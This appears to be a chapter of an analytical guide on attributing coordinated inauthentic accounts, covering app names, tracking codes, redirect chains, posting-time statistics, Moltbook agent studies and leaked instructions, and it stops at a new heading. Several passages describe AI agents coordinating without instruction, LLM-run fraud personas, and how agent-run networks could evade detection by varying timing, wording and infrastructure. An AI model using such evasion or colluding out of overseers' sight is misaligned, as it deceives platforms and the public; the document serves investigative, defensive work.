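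The largest group of similarly named apps, 48 called "erased" followed by a number, is harder to interpret. A total of 1,453 accounts used them in 12 campaigns, from Serbia to Honduras. Pote and colleagues infer that a company rented out posting services to many operators, though they could not confirm it because the apps are gone. But the names also look like labels Twitter might have assigned automatically to deleted apps. If so, the apps may have nothing in common except that they were deleted. That would also fit the campaigns' unrelated topics and the apps' almost uncorrelated daily activity.

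Other clusters are plainly odd:

- A family of 33 apps for web games called RoundYearFun appeared in eight countries' operations. The researchers signed a test account up to one of them, and the app followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts without asking.
- A commercial tool called Twibble, which turns news feeds into tweets, joined 105 accounts from Russian and Venezuelan operations.
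- Twitter Lite, Twitter's own lightweight app, joined 84 accounts from Russian and Iranian ones.

The Twitter Lite cluster appeared because the researchers measured rarity only among accounts that Twitter had already suspended. Fewer than 500 of those accounts used Twitter Lite, so the app looked rare, although it had a great many ordinary users. The researchers also linked accounts only if their similarity was exactly 1, which mostly happens when two accounts have a single app left after filtering, as C and D do in the example above.

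Clusters like these matter because researchers have drawn large conclusions from similar data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported intentional cooperation among thirteen states, with Russia and Iran as one of two case studies. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues reassessed such claims in *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), which Silva and colleagues cite as an example of how suitable comparison accounts can change conclusions about coordination. The accounts removed in a single takedown may also belong to more than one network. Twitter described a set of pro-government Venezuelan accounts it suspended in 2021 as one network, but Stanford researchers wrote in *Maduro's Menagerie* that they looked more like four or five separate groups.

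Pote and colleagues did use ordinary accounts for comparison when they tested app names as a detection signal. Adding app names to five other signals, such as shared links and hashtags, raised the median score across 26 operations from 0.56 to 0.64, on the same scale as before. The score rose in every operation except the Cuban one, but it is still far too low to justify accusing an individual account. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on newer networks because X, formerly Twitter, no longer releases app names.

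### Tracking codes on websites

Website owners who use Google Analytics to count visitors put a short code in each page, and for years that code contained their account number. One account can cover many sites, so the same number on two sites usually means that the same people manage both.

The social media analyst Lawrence Alexander used tracking codes to investigate an anonymous gallery of pro-Kremlin memes (Global Voices, 2015). The gallery's code appeared on seven other sites, including one that posed as a Ukrainian project while collecting compromising material on Ukrainian officials. One of the sites had a second code, which led to nineteen more sites, and those led to three more codes. Alexander wrote that the codes proved the sites were managed together but could not show who was in charge.

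To identify a person behind the sites, Alexander checked their domain registration records, most of which listed the same email address. A page on the Russian social network VKontakte listed that address under a man's name. His name and date of birth matched an entry in a leaked list of Internet Research Agency employees. He neither confirmed nor denied involvement. This evidence depends on the leaked list being genuine, and someone else on the list dismissed the leaks as a provocation, but the name, birth date and subject matter are very unlikely to all agree by chance.

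A web agency may put its own tracking code on the sites of unrelated clients, and someone who copies a page may copy the code with it. Investigators therefore check what else the sites have in common. The method has also become harder to use. According to the investigative group Bellingcat, quoted by beSpacific, Google has been replacing the old codes with ones that reveal less about who controls a site. Bellingcat built a tool to collect the old codes from archived copies of web pages.

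Features that are common on their own can link websites when they appear in a rare combination. In December 2025, Meta attributed a long-running Iranian operation called Endless Mayfly to the International Union of Virtual Media, a propaganda group under US sanctions. The operation's recent websites shared recycled analytics tags, common plugins and the same style of footer. Meta found in public searches that this combination was extremely rare, and it led the company to an Iranian web designer who had run a core part of a network that Facebook removed in 2018. The operators had also tried to hide their hosting in early 2024 by moving many sites to new IP addresses, but they moved them all at once, which gave investigators another link between the sites.

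### Doppelganger's chain of domains

Doppelganger is a Russian campaign that has published false articles on copies of real newspapers' websites since 2022. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, lists two Russian companies, Struktura and the Social Design Agency, as its alleged operators. Qurium's *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024) traced how a link on Twitter led a reader to a fake article. Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics group, found four stages:

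1. The reader clicks on a disposable front domain, which nobody has reason to recognise.
2. The front domain passes the reader to an intermediary domain.
3. The intermediary passes the reader to a server with advertising software that checks where the reader is. Only people in the target country go on.
4. The server sends the reader to the copied newspaper site.

There were only about 50 intermediary domains for every 1,000 front domains. Blocking front domains one by one achieves little, but an investigator can follow the redirects to connect hundreds of accounts that posted different links, because those links soon lead to the same few domains.

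The shared hosting of these domains is weaker evidence, as it usually is. Qurium found many of the front domains on networks that also hosted phishing sites, malware and shops for stolen cards. Old versions of internet registry records showed links between the hosting companies that later edits had removed. These records helped identify Doppelganger's suppliers, but not who was paying them.

Qurium's estimates of scale need similar care. A shorter summary, *How Russia uses EU companies for propaganda*, attributes more than 300 blocks of addresses and 100,000 IP addresses to Doppelganger, and concludes that the operation must have serious outside funding. The longer report gives the same figures for the whole group of hosting companies, which also had many criminal customers. Doppelganger's share, and therefore its cost, could be much smaller.

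The campaign also used a commercial service called Kehr to hide its links from moderators. Correctiv, a German investigative newsroom, counted at least 147 disposable domains that Doppelganger used through it. But Qurium reported in *When Kehr meets VexTrio* that the service also helped Bitcoin scams get past Facebook's moderation. Finding Kehr behind a link is therefore a reason to investigate further, but only weak evidence that Doppelganger is responsible.

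### A shared image that proved too little

OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a banned group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that produced comments and cartoons attacking US technology policy. Suspected fake accounts on X then posted the comments and cartoons. One of the X accounts had also posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line", had already shared. OpenAI wrote that this was "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection between the two operations".

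OpenAI was right to hold back. Anyone can save and repost a public image, and accounts that promote Chinese government positions are the most likely to do so. The fair comparison is therefore with other pro-Beijing accounts, not X users in general, and reposting could be fairly common among those accounts.

OpenAI went further with a different set of X accounts, which had falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. It judged that they were probably part of the same network as the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts. Accounts from the data-leak group had reposted a post that came from the banned ChatGPT users. Both groups had also quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours, and OpenAI checked everyone else who had quoted it and found that they all looked fake. All these accounts dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. Checking the other quoting accounts was the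 most useful step, because it tested whether ordinary users had quoted the tweet too. OpenAI was the target of the data-leak claims, so it is reassuring that it published its reasons.

### X's location labels

In November 2025, X added a label to profiles showing the country or region where the account is based, which gave the public a small part of the information that normally only platforms see. The label helped with some suspected networks. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, had long suspected that Iran controlled certain accounts posing as British people with views on Scottish independence. Huo (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that one of them now had the label "Connected via Iran Android App".

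But the labels had many errors. The profile of Hank Green, an American author and YouTuber, placed him in Japan, according to Fortune (2025). X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed an old process for estimating location, Social Media Today reported. He said some accounts had the wrong country of creation because users had joined through a virtual private network (VPN) or servers in another region. Soon after the launch, X removed the country of creation, Axios (2025) reported. By then people had spread a false claim that the US Department of Homeland Security ran its account from Israel.

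In British Columbia, X's location labels at first placed the accounts of two political parties and the Conservative caucus outside Canada, and a rival party boasted that it alone was free of foreign influence. A Conservative legislator shared a screenshot that placed an anti-logging protest account in the United States, and concluded that foreign activists were shaping the debate. The Tyee (2025) found that the screenshot left out the symbol X uses to warn that a location may be wrong.

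Linvill and the legislator used the same kind of label, but Linvill's reading was much more likely to be right because he already had reasons to suspect the Scottish accounts and expected them to be labelled Iran. People who browse the labels for surprises will mostly find mistakes and travellers. A country label also can't show that two accounts share an operator, since millions of people can live in the same country.

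### What agents still have to share

Language models and image generators can supply new text and a new face for every persona, so an operator no longer has to copy either. Copied pictures and phrases, which outside investigators have relied on most, will become less common. They have not vanished, partly because people still make some choices that software could make. *Young, attractive, fans of football, Orbán and relationship drama*, by the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, describes 87 Facebook profiles that promoted Hungary's then governing party, most of them with convincing AI-generated photos. Lakmusz thought that people ran the profiles. It linked them through a combination of features, including 2025 creation dates, appearances on each other's friend lists and repetitive political posts. Two of the personas had used the same profile picture at different times.

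An agent also needs somewhere to run and accounts to operate. *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* (2026), by the security company Trend Micro, shows how much infrastructure even one automated persona can require. A Russian-speaking fraudster posed as an American patriot on Telegram to about 17,000 subscribers, using posts written by Google's Gemini model. The operation used rented servers, a proxy in the Netherlands, tunnels to hide the servers, a Telegram bot and 73 access keys for Gemini, most of them probably stolen. Gemini also wrote the fraudster's credentials into a single file on request. Trend Micro found the whole working environment exposed. If the fraudster had run fifty personas from it, the discovery would have linked them all.

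Agents could make this kind of discovery rarer, however. Gemini did most of the work on the servers, the proxy and the keys within about a day, and an operator could have an agent build a separate set for each persona. People reuse equipment partly because setting it up is tedious, which matters less when an agent does the work. Accounts, phone numbers and proxies still cost money for each persona, and operators often buy them in bulk. Personas may then share a supplier more often than a server, which would leave investigators with the same problem as IntelEye's bought accounts.

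An operator can also use real people's infrastructure. In the December 2025 report, Meta described a campaign in which freelancers in several African countries ran pages posing as local news outlets, probably on behalf of people in Russia. Each freelancer worked independently, so Meta inferred central direction from their ads, which were the same or nearly the same, often ran within two days of each other, and shared odd spellings such as "4ng0la" and "fr@nce". An agent that rewrote each ad would have removed that link. Meta would then have had to look for the common client in messages or payments outside its platform.

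## Posting times and synchronised behaviour

Most posts carry a public timestamp, so outsiders can study timing even when a platform doesn't release phone numbers or IP addresses. An operator may give every persona a separate server and still have them all post between nine and five, because the same staff run them during working hours. A shared daily rhythm can show where and how the operators work. Near-simultaneous acts, such as several accounts replying to one post within seconds, can show that one person or program triggered them all. Investigators need to assess the two signals separately because they fail in different ways.

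### Office hours and meal breaks

The best-known case of accounts posting on a shared schedule is Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese campaign that researchers had followed since 2019 as separate clusters of spam. In August 2023, Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages that it linked to the campaign. People in different parts of China ran the accounts in clusters, and each cluster followed a clear shift pattern in Beijing time. Posts came in bursts in mid-morning and early afternoon, stopped for lunch and supper, and picked up again in the evening. Meta inferred that the people running each cluster may have shared a workplace.

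To find a pattern like this, an investigator converts all the timestamps to one time zone, counts the posts in each hour of the day and looks for regular gaps. A few dozen posts from one account make an uneven chart, so it helps to combine posts from accounts that other evidence has already linked.

A shared daily posting rhythm is weak evidence of a common operator on its own. Hundreds of millions of people stop for lunch at about noon Beijing time, and Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia are in the same time zone. Public holidays can narrow this down a little, since the week-long October holiday in mainland China is an ordinary working week in Singapore.

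Daily posting rhythm is more useful for showing that a persona is false. Someone who claims to teach in Ohio but posts most nights at 2 a.m. and never in the afternoon is probably not living on Ohio time. Ohio's clocks also change in March and November, while China's do not. If the account's routine shifts by an hour in Ohio time on those dates, its operator is probably following a clock somewhere else.

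Meta had better evidence that the Spamouflage clusters belonged together. Accounts operated from places hundreds of miles apart repeatedly used the same proxies, often in the United States. Hundreds of accounts posted the same first-person comments on many different sites. Some comments included a serial number, as if copied from a numbered list. The shifts suggest several offices, and the shared proxies and comments suggest that those offices got them from a central source.

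Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) announced that the company had tied activity on more than 50 apps to one operation for the first time, and had linked it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Meta did not explain further how it linked the operation to the Chinese government, though posting times are among the signals it generally uses. Posts made during Beijing working hours could come from a police office or a marketing firm, so Meta must have had other evidence for the sponsor.

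In an agent-run network, a scheduler can randomise posting times or imitate a working day. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, interviewed three experts, who all doubted that timing could be a primary signal. The operator's working hours may still show when people step in, for instance if every persona switches to a new topic at ten in the morning Beijing time.

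### How often strangers coincide

Two accounts that often post in the same minute can look coordinated, so an investigator needs to know how often this would happen by luck. Suppose two unrelated accounts each publish 600 posts over 30 days, which contain 43,200 minutes. If both post at random moments, the expected number of coincidences is

(posts by A × posts by B) ÷ number of windows = 600 × 600 ÷ 43,200 ≈ 8

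But people don't post around the clock. If both accounts are active only during the same eight hours a day, their posts fall within 14,400 minutes and the expected number of matches rises from 8 to 25. An investigator who assumed round-the-clock posting would calculate that chance produces 25 or more matches in only about one in 400,000 pairs. They would then conclude that the accounts were almost certainly coordinated, even though the accounts shared only their working hours.

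Shared interests have an even larger effect. The last row of this table is for two hypothetical football fans, who each write half their posts during the same ten two-hour matches and the rest at random times.

| Posting pattern of both accounts | Same second | Same minute | Same ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the whole day | 0.14 | 8 | 83 |
| Within the same eight hours | 0.42 | 25 | 250 |
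| Half during the same ten matches | 1.3 | 77 | 771 |

Each figure is the average number of pairs of posts, one from each account, that would fall in the same window by chance. Narrow windows produce fewer chance matches, but they miss software that spaces the accounts' posts a minute or two apart.

Investigators can test whether shared hours explain two accounts' coinciding posts by moving one account's posts forward exactly a day and counting the coinciding posts again. This preserves each account's daily schedule but breaks any link between particular posts. If the count hardly changes, the shared hours explain it. If it falls sharply, something made the accounts act together on particular occasions, though that could still be a news event or a sports match. Chance coincidences also become more likely as more accounts are compared. A thousand accounts form about 500,000 pairs, so a coincidence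 with odds of one in 400,000 for any given pair will probably turn up somewhere.

Imprecise timestamps can also make posts appear simultaneous by coincidence. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, compared 1,063 tweets by Russian trolls on the day of a 2016 US presidential debate with 1,063 random election tweets from the day of a 2024 debate. In the 2016 set, 91 per cent of the tweets shared a time slot with another tweet, compared with 8 per cent in the 2024 set. Cho and Yoon suggest that this and other differences are consistent with operators turning to generative AI.

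The timing result probably reflects how precisely the tweets' times were recorded. Cho and Yoon describe the slots as seconds, but the 2016 tweets filled only 334 of them, and the period studied lasted about 430 minutes. If the 2016 file recorded times only to the minute, about 92 per cent of the tweets would share a slot by chance. The 2024 tweets filled 1,017 slots, which is consistent with times recorded to the second. They also came from election talk in general and not from a known network, so the comparison is not good evidence that operators changed their behaviour.

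### When accounts have the same reason to act

Accounts may act together because they have the same reason to, and calculations of the odds of coincidence do not cover this. In March 2026, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT exposed a network of about ten accounts on X that spread invented or exaggerated news about war and politics. According to BeInCrypto's *If Meme Coin Scammers Can Do This*, the operators bought accounts that already had followers, gave them AI-generated personas and had them repost one another. On 22 February, ten of the accounts promoted a token called ORAMAMA and never mentioned it again. ZachXBT estimated that the scheme made six-figure profits. Shortly after ZachXBT published the findings, all 11 accounts blocked the investigator at the same time, which the article treated as a sign of a single operator.

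Few accounts on X ever promote that token or block ZachXBT, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But a token's seller can pay ten separate promoters to post on the same day, and none of them would have any reason to mention it. Those accounts would share a customer but have different operators. ZachXBT had also just publicly accused all 11 accounts, which gave each owner a reason to block him at about the same time.

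Eleven blocks within a few seconds would be hard to explain without one person or program behind them, but 11 blocks over an afternoon would be much weaker evidence. The article describes the blocks only as simultaneous. To get exact times, an investigator has to check all the accounts repeatedly after publication and record when each one changes. The accounts also reposted one another and followed the same routine, so a single operator or a small team is still the most likely explanation.

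### Regular intervals on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timestamps of 226,938 posts from its first two weeks to try to tell which agents ran by themselves and which had people prompting them. Agents on Moltbook use software called OpenClaw, which wakes each agent on a schedule, usually every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at regular intervals, and that a person stepping in would break the pattern.

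The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15 per cent scored as autonomous and 55 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

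These thresholds are hard to defend. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours but posts at only half its wake-ups, chosen at random, would score about 0.7 and count as ambiguous, even though no human had intervened. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

Li had no list of agents known to be autonomous, so the main check on the method was a natural experiment. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when it came back on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 88 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 37 per cent overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first, which supported the method.

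But the same paper reports that the share of regular agents rose from 9 per cent before the shutdown to 48 per cent in the days after it, and attributes the rise to autonomous agents resuming before their human competitors. The two explanations can't both be right, and either result would have counted as support. Since all the agents needed new credentials, the order of return may mostly show which owners noticed first.

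The shutdown could also have distorted the scores. An agent that posted every four hours for two days before it and a week after it would have one interval of about 68 hours. That gap alone would raise its score from 0 to about 1.7, so the method would class a perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. The steps Li lists remove intervals shorter than a second but would not remove this gap. Agents that posted just after the restart were probably more likely than later arrivals to have been active before it, so the gap could explain why so many of them looked irregular. It would also explain why agents looked more regular in the shorter periods that Li examined separately after the restart.

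Even a reliable version of this measure would show how an agent runs, not who owns it. To find agents with the same owner, Li looked at names. In the first part of the data, 6,823 of 22,020 agents belonged to groups of three or more with the same base name, such as 167 agents called "coalition_node" plus a number or suffix. A shared base name is good evidence of common ownership when the name is unusual. But another of the largest groups was "Gpt", with 125 agents, and many unrelated owners could have chosen that name.

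The study also found four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32 per cent of the total at that point. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li took this as direct evidence that a single operator coordinated them. But the accounts mostly commented on new posts, and separate programs watching the same list of new posts would also reach each one at similar times. The dates are more suggestive, because 99.8 per cent of the accounts' dated comments came on one day, 5 February, after which all four practically stopped. Their comments were no more alike across accounts than within each account, and Li accepts that there may have been several operators. A single operator seems likely only if the accounts also share an owner in Moltbook's records.

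Researchers at the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. It showed that roughly 17,000 human accounts owned 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. It was therefore normal for agents on Moltbook to share an owner, and the platform could have identified those that did by looking up their owners.

### Automation is not common control

A later Moltbook study flagged far more accounts. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, classified 115,232 of 174,458 agents, or 66 per cent, as "puppets", their word for coordinated inauthentic accounts. An agent needed only one of four signals to count:

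| Signal | What triggered it | Agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
| Bursts | Three or more posts in a row, each less than a second apart | 98,504 |
| Duplicate text | Nearly identical posts by one agent or a cluster of agents | 80,960 |
| Synchrony | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

The two signals that flagged most of the agents are weak evidence of common control. Three posts in a second show that software is posting, as expected on a site for AI agents, and a single agent can trigger the duplicate-text signal by repeating itself. Only the synchrony signal always involves several accounts acting together, and it flagged 27 agents, enough for at most two separate groups.

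Lu and colleagues checked 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged that 94 per cent were correctly classified. But automation is much easier to recognise from an account's posts than shared ownership is, so the figure of 66 per cent is not a good estimate of how many agents belonged to coordinated networks. Who owned the accounts may not matter much for the researchers' main question, which was whether removing such accounts changed the structure of the network.

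*Agents in the Wild* (2026) tested more directly whether apparently independent Moltbook agents had the same operator. It found at least one sign of this in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (14 per cent), and the signs included identical posts, similar names and activity in the same ten-minute windows. The largest group was 136 agents that posted the same line of code 2,411 times to claim a cryptocurrency token. The line looks like a fixed command that anyone claiming the token would have to copy, so it is weak evidence that the agents shared an owner.

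The site itself can also make agents act together. Li found that 86 per cent of first contacts between agents came when one commented on another's new post. Agents that wake up and read the same list will often reach the same post within minutes. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) defines a coordination episode as several agents acting on one post within a few minutes, and reports that 98 per cent of episodes lasted less than a day. It warns that such behaviour need not be malicious and that its labels are not established facts. It also reports that posts with these episodes received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts without them. This is partly circular, because a burst of comments is itself early engagement.

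### Agents that coordinate without orders

Accounts run by AI agents can act together without a person telling them to, because agents with the same goal may behave alike. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested this in a simulated social network of 50 agents that all used the same language model. Ten agents were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and 40 played ordinary users. The team ran the simulation three times in each of three conditions, for 50 rounds each time. In the first condition, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third they also held regular discussions to agree on a strategy.

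| Measure | Goal only | Know teammates | Plan together | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the posts they reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of the text they wrote | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | about 0.62 |
| Share of reshares that went to campaign agents | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | not applicable |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that telling agents who their teammates were worked nearly as well as letting them plan together. They write that the agents were given no explicit guidelines on coordination, but according to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also told the agents to coordinate. The result therefore doesn't show that agents will coordinate without being told to.

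The goal-only condition is a better test, and it already produced most of the effect. Agents that didn't know who their teammates were still directed 82 per cent of their reshares to them, and wrote posts almost as similar as those of agents that planned together. A shared goal and a shared model seem to be enough to make accounts look coordinated, so similar behaviour may reflect common instructions even when the accounts exchange no messages.

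It could also reflect separate owners with the same politics. To check this, an investigator would need a comparison with ten campaign agents from ten different owners who supported the same candidate, which the experiment didn't include. The experiment also ran in rounds rather than in real time, so it can't show whether such agents would post within seconds of each other.

*TeleTwin* (2026), a study of simulated Telegram discussions, reports that most methods for detecting coordination look for surface overlap, such as identical links, copied text or closely synchronised posts. Agents that varied both their timing and their wording would leave little of this evidence.

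Real agents have coordinated, apparently without their developers intending it. In 2026, a research group called the Nightingale Collective reported that thousands of agents had turned a small German wiki into a message board. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI models doing web research, posted about 18,000 times in six weeks, mostly to pass on answers and keep one another informed. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested whether the timing of their edits would reveal the coordination.

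The test counted pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours by two different agents. It then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times to see what count chance would produce. The first attempt was flawed because the code had already discarded every pair by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, so shuffling the names could only lower the count. The test would have given a significant result whatever the agents had done, so its p-value of about 0.0005 was not evidence of coordination.

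In the corrected test, 89 per cent of 27,162 pairs came from different agents, significantly fewer than expected by chance. Mostly, single agents were returning to pages they were already working on. Yet about 32 per cent of all the edits Murtuza examined contained the language of a relay, such as status requests, round numbers and signatures. The timing test gave evidence against coordination that was obvious to anyone reading the posts. Murtuza also warns that the test has limited power to tell moderate coordination from chance.

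These agents appear to have come from one company, but agents with different owners could coordinate their accounts through a public page in the same way. An investigator who concluded that those accounts shared an operator would be wrong.

### Outages

Accounts that stop posting at the same time may depend on the same infrastructure. If one server runs 50 personas and fails, all 50 should stop at once and resume together when it recovers. The operator does not choose when an outage happens, so shared outages could be better evidence than posting times, which are easy to set.

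Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, between 7 and 11 October 2026. Viral posts on X then claimed that supposedly Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of the German party AfD, Donald Trump and the British party Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that six of the most widely shared posts had drawn 6.3 million views. The most cited chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak, but it did not count social media accounts. Most of the traffic came from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine.

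Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, compared the AfD community on Sunday 11 October with the Sunday before. It counted 40,365 posts from 1,022 accounts, down from 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts. Posts fell by 4 per cent, but the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent in the previous 11 weeks. None of the communities named in the claims had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

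This is strong evidence against a collapse. It can't exclude a smaller effect, because if one post in twenty had come from accounts that depended on Yandex, normal variation would have hidden their disappearance. It also doesn't show that the communities contained no Russian-run accounts, since an operator in Russia doesn't have to use Yandex. A more sensitive test would list the accounts that had posted every day before the strikes, count those that stopped during the outage and resumed after it, and compare the total with the same count for ordinary weeks.

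An outage at a large model vendor could silence thousands of unrelated customers' agents at once. Few unrelated accounts will depend on the same rented server, so accounts that go silent when one server fails are more likely to share an operator. When Moltbook restarted, owners had to reconnect their agents, and someone with 88 of them would probably have done so in one session. Agents that came back within the same few minutes may therefore have had the same owner. Investigators could check how often that was true against the platform's ownership records.

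## Posts from the wrong persona and leaked instructions

Operators can choose when each persona posts, but they sometimes publish the wrong text by accident. People post from the wrong account or paste in their instructions along with the message. Scripts publish whatever a language model returns, even a refusal, and agents can mix up what two personas know. Some of these mistakes show that accounts share an operator, but many show only that software wrote the post, which is also true of many unconnected accounts.

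| What appears | Does it show automation? | Does it show a common operator? |
|---|---|---|
| A post meant for another persona | No | Yes, if the text clearly belongs to one particular account |
| Instructions pasted in with a post | No | Not quite: if several accounts post the same ones, their orders came from one source |
| A model's refusal or error message | Usually | No |
| The prompt an operator gave a model | Usually | Only if it is distinctive and several accounts publish it |
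| A persona contradicting itself | Weakly | No |
| Another persona's unpublished details | Not by itself | Yes, strongly |
| Obedience to a stranger's instructions | Usually | No |

Any of these can also be a joke or a forgery. In one case OpenAI investigated, someone had probably faked the signs of AI use.

### Pasted instructions and mixed-up accounts

In July 2021, a Facebook account in the name of Wilson Edwards, supposedly a Swiss biologist, claimed that the United States was intimidating World Health Organization scientists who were studying the origins of COVID-19. The Swiss embassy in Beijing found no record of such a citizen. According to Meta's *November 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), about 100 fake accounts posted links to Edwards's claim and to a Yahoo News article within minutes of each other. So did another group of accounts, many of them the real accounts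 of employees of Chinese state infrastructure companies in more than 20 countries.

On 26 July, an account in Indonesia posted the two links together with the instructions for sharing them. The instructions, in Chinese, were addressed to "leaders and colleagues", who were asked to forward the links on overseas social media accounts and told to report the reactions by 15:00 "tomorrow (July 26)". So someone must have written them on 25 July, the day the other accounts began sharing the links. The date makes it less likely that the poster invented the instructions afterwards.

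In another case in September, an account in Singapore made two posts in the same minute, each with a link and a short Chinese text. One text was an instruction to keep guiding public opinion on the origins of the pandemic, and the other was a report that 77 media outlets had republished a story. A few hours later, a Page in the Philippines published the same links and texts as a numbered list. Meta found that the Page's administrator had no connection to the Singapore account, and concluded that both had probably copied from a common source.

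These posts are good evidence that someone was sending the same tasks to people in several countries. Unrelated users might share the same two news links, but they would not also have the same reporting deadline. The posts do not show that one operator controlled the accounts, because many of the employees were using their own. They also do not identify who sent the tasks. Meta found links between the fake accounts and employees of Sichuan Silence, a Chinese information security firm, but it relied on technical evidence that could not have come from the pasted text.

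A post from the wrong account can be harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers STORM-2035, a probably Iranian operation whose accounts posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. One account that normally wrote in English about Scotland posted in Spanish that Israeli airstrikes had destroyed more than 80 tents in Khan Younis, in southern Gaza. OpenAI wrote that the switch "may indicate an operator error". The network also ran Spanish-speaking personas, so an operator could easily have pasted a tweet into the wrong account.

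The tweet alone would prove little, since plenty of people in Scotland know some Spanish and care about Gaza. It would be much stronger evidence if the same text had appeared under one of the Spanish-speaking personas, or if it had mentioned that persona's family or home town. OpenAI didn't need that, because its records contained the Persian prompts used to generate the tweets, usually a dozen at a time, in Spanish or English.

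The same report describes Visionary Advisory Group, supposedly a consultancy in Turkey. The menu on the English version of its website included the Chinese characters for "contact us", the only Chinese on the site. This casts doubt on the Turkish identity, although a web designer or a template could have introduced the characters. They were also in the traditional form, which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not in mainland China, so an investigator who had only the website might have looked in the wrong place. OpenAI could see that the operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, mostly during mainland business hours, and thought the operation probably came from China.

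Operators who assemble posts from ready-made parts also combine the wrong ones. Meta's *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) shows a Spamouflage account on the blogging site Medium that published an article in Chinese and in English, with the headlines swapped. According to OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), Doppelganger put a comment about Ukraine on a video of news footage from Gaza on the meme site 9GAG. Mismatches like these suggest that somebody was posting from a stock of material without reading it. They link accounts only if the same material turns up elsewhere. Some of Spamouflage's headlines, such as "Rummors and truth of COVID-19", were so odd that Meta could search for them on other sites.

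On 9GAG, the replies were better evidence of a common operator than the mistaken caption was. Three to five accounts answered each of the campaign's posts with messages like "hahaha" or "lol". Most of these accounts were created on the same date, and they never engaged with anything else on the site, whereas people who enjoy one meme usually look at others.

### The fox8 botnet

In 2023, researchers found a network of automated Twitter accounts by searching for ChatGPT refusals posted as tweets. At the time, ChatGPT often described itself "as an AI language model" when it declined a request. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were posting or retweeting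 something ChatGPT had written, so the phrase alone was not reliable evidence of automation.

While checking the accounts, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites, one of which was called fox8.news. They picked out the 1,140 accounts that had linked to any of the three and named the network fox8. The evidence that the accounts belonged together came mainly from the websites and from how the accounts treated one another:

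- Someone registered two of the domains on 8 February 2023 and the third on the following day. All three used the same IP address and apparently the same design, and all urged visitors to install suspicious software.
- Each account followed about 13 of the others on average, with much less variation than is normal on Twitter.
- Any one fox8 account had a 0.2 per cent chance of having replied to any other. For the remaining accounts that had used the phrase, the figure was 0.016 per cent.

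The replies are especially useful because the researchers did not use them to choose the accounts. They did use the websites, so all 1,140 accounts would be expected to share them.

An investigator who treated the phrase as the mark of one operator would also have added many other people's bots to the network that promoted cryptocurrency. If 24 per cent of the 9,112 accounts were bots, as the sample suggests, that is about 2,200 bots, of which roughly 1,000 had nothing to do with the three websites. The sample was small, so the number of unrelated bots could be anywhere from a few hundred to nearly 2,000.

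Published refusals reveal something about an operator's instructions. Yang and Menczer found 1,205 self-revealing tweets among the fox8 accounts' recent posts. In 81 per cent, the model refused to write something harmful or hateful, and in another 12 per cent it said it could not do what the operator had asked, such as browse Twitter. But they warn against concluding that the network mostly wrote abuse, because a model rarely refuses a harmless request, and a tweet written without a refusal looks like any other.

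### What a search for slips misses

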